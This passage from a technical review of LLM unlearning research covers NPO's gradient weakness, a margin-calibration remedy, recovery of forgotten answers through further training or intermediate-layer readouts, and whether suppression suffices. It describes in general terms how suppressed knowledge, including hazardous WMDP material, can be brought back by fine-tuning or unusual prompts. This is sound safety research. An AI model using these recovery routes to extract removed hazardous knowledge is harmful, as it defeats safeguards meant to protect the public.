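NPO has a further problem because it applies one weight to the whole answer. Once a single token has become extremely unlikely, the gradient shrinks for all the other tokens, including any that still need to become less likely.

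The paper also proves that the cliff must appear if the retain term keeps the correct token's average log-odds above the retrained model's margin. When the correct token has probability p, a rival's probability can't exceed 1 − p, so the margin is at least the correct token's log-odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. The unlearned model's margin must therefore be higher than the retrained model's.

The proof does not explain why such a floor should exist. The balance described above makes a floor plausible for saturating losses. GradDiff, RMU and UNDIAL keep updating the model even when a token is already unlikely, so that explanation does not apply to them, and the paper assumes the floor. In 34 of the 42 combinations, the measured log-odds were high enough to guarantee the result without any assumption. In the other eight, only the measured margins support it. The cliff is therefore a well-supported observation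 for these models, but there is a convincing explanation for only some of the losses.

### A penalty that does not fade

With all 14 methods, a little further training brought back a substantial part of the suppressed material. More came back when the margin was higher, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.91 across the three model sizes. Seven variants of NPO, several of them designed to prevent this recovery, did no better on average than ordinary NPO.

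The paper's remedy, margin calibration, is a short extra round of training that can follow any unlearning method. It adds the loss

L_margin(θ) = average over tokens of (1/κ) · ln(1 + exp(κ(m − m_ref)))

where m_ref is the retrained model's margin for the same token and κ is 5. The derivative with respect to m is σ(κ(m − m_ref)), which depends on the distance from the target and not on the token's probability. If the margin is 2 above the target, the push is practically at full strength. It is 0.5 at the target and 0.007 once the margin is 1 below it. The original unlearning loss stays in place, and a KL term limits changes in the model's predictions on general instructions.

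Margin calibration reduced the return of forgotten answers in every comparison, but it also greatly reduced model utility. For the smallest model on the 10% set, average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when the same evaluator scored the models before and after calibration. General knowledge declined less, with MMLU accuracy at the two larger sizes staying within 0.03 of its earlier level for 11 of the 14 methods. The paper attributes part of the utility loss to unnecessary pressure on ordinary tokens, which better weighting can reduce, and the rest to lowering the margin itself.

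Many of the models also went far past the target. On the smallest model, the average margin ended 30.8 below the retrained model's, which makes the correct token about 10¹³ times less likely relative to its most likely alternative than in the retrained model. Only two of the 14 methods passed the usual threshold for forget quality. Their margins were the closest below the target, at 0.9 and 1.0 under it, but their utility was only 0.04 and 0.07. Such severe damage makes resistance to further training harder to interpret, because a badly damaged model may also be slow to relearn anything.

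A variant takes its margins from the original model, so it does not need a retrained one. It prevented recovery nearly as well, but average utility fell further, to 0.07.

### Knowledge that does not reach the output

A model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers, the hidden state, into a logit for each token. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) show in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that the hidden state can contain an answer that has no effect on the output. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a change in the hidden state adds 5 to each. The softmax function still gives the same probabilities, so nobody could detect the change from the output.

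Their theorem puts limits on both quantities. Suppose the answer shifts the hidden state along one direction by an amount μ, and the hidden state also varies randomly along it with variance τ². Let ε measure how unequally a shift in that direction changes the logits. Under the theorem's assumptions about the random variation,

information about the answer in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

information about the answer in the hidden state ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ) ÷ τ²)

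N(μ) is a measure of spread that equals the variance if μ is normally distributed. If ε is 0, the output contains no information about the answer. But if μ is normal with the same variance as the random variation, the hidden state still contains at least 0.35 nats (half a bit) of information about the answer.

The theorem shows only that such concealment is possible. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested for it in the intermediate layers of unlearned models on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and found substantial traces of the forgotten answers. For example, the correct answer to a MUSE question about the year of Elton John's stag party is 2005. The NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model 2000, but the researchers obtained 2005 from an intermediate layer of each. They propose an additional forget term that penalises the information they can extract from several layers at once.

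Recovering an answer doesn't always prove that the model had kept it. Ren and colleagues describe one type of test that can make a model produce text it has never seen. A fair test would apply the same procedure to a retrained model and count only the difference.

### When suppression is enough

Ren and colleagues argue that a commercial product may not need true removal if the model no longer reproduces the material under expected conditions of use. The argument is strongest when a company runs the model on its own servers and users can send it questions but can't retrain it or read its hidden states, because the weaknesses described above then matter less. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* likewise counts suppression as a defence against users who can only query the model under standard conditions.

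However, the condition about expected use excludes many cases. Paraphrases can come up in ordinary conversation, as the NPO examples show, and some users will deliberately try unusual prompts. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used such prompts to recover 54% of the forgotten knowledge without access to the model's weights. A developer who relies on suppression therefore has to test many more questions and replies than the forget set contains.

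Keeping the weights private does not rule out further training, because developers regularly update their own models. According to Ren and colleagues, harmless training on related material can bring forgotten information back, so an update made for another purpose could accidentally undo the suppression. Developers would have to repeat the forgetting tests after each update. If they publish the weights, they can no longer test every update, and suppression is then a poor safeguard for hazardous knowledge.

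The argument is weaker still for deletion requests, because good behaviour under normal use can't show that the company has erased the data.
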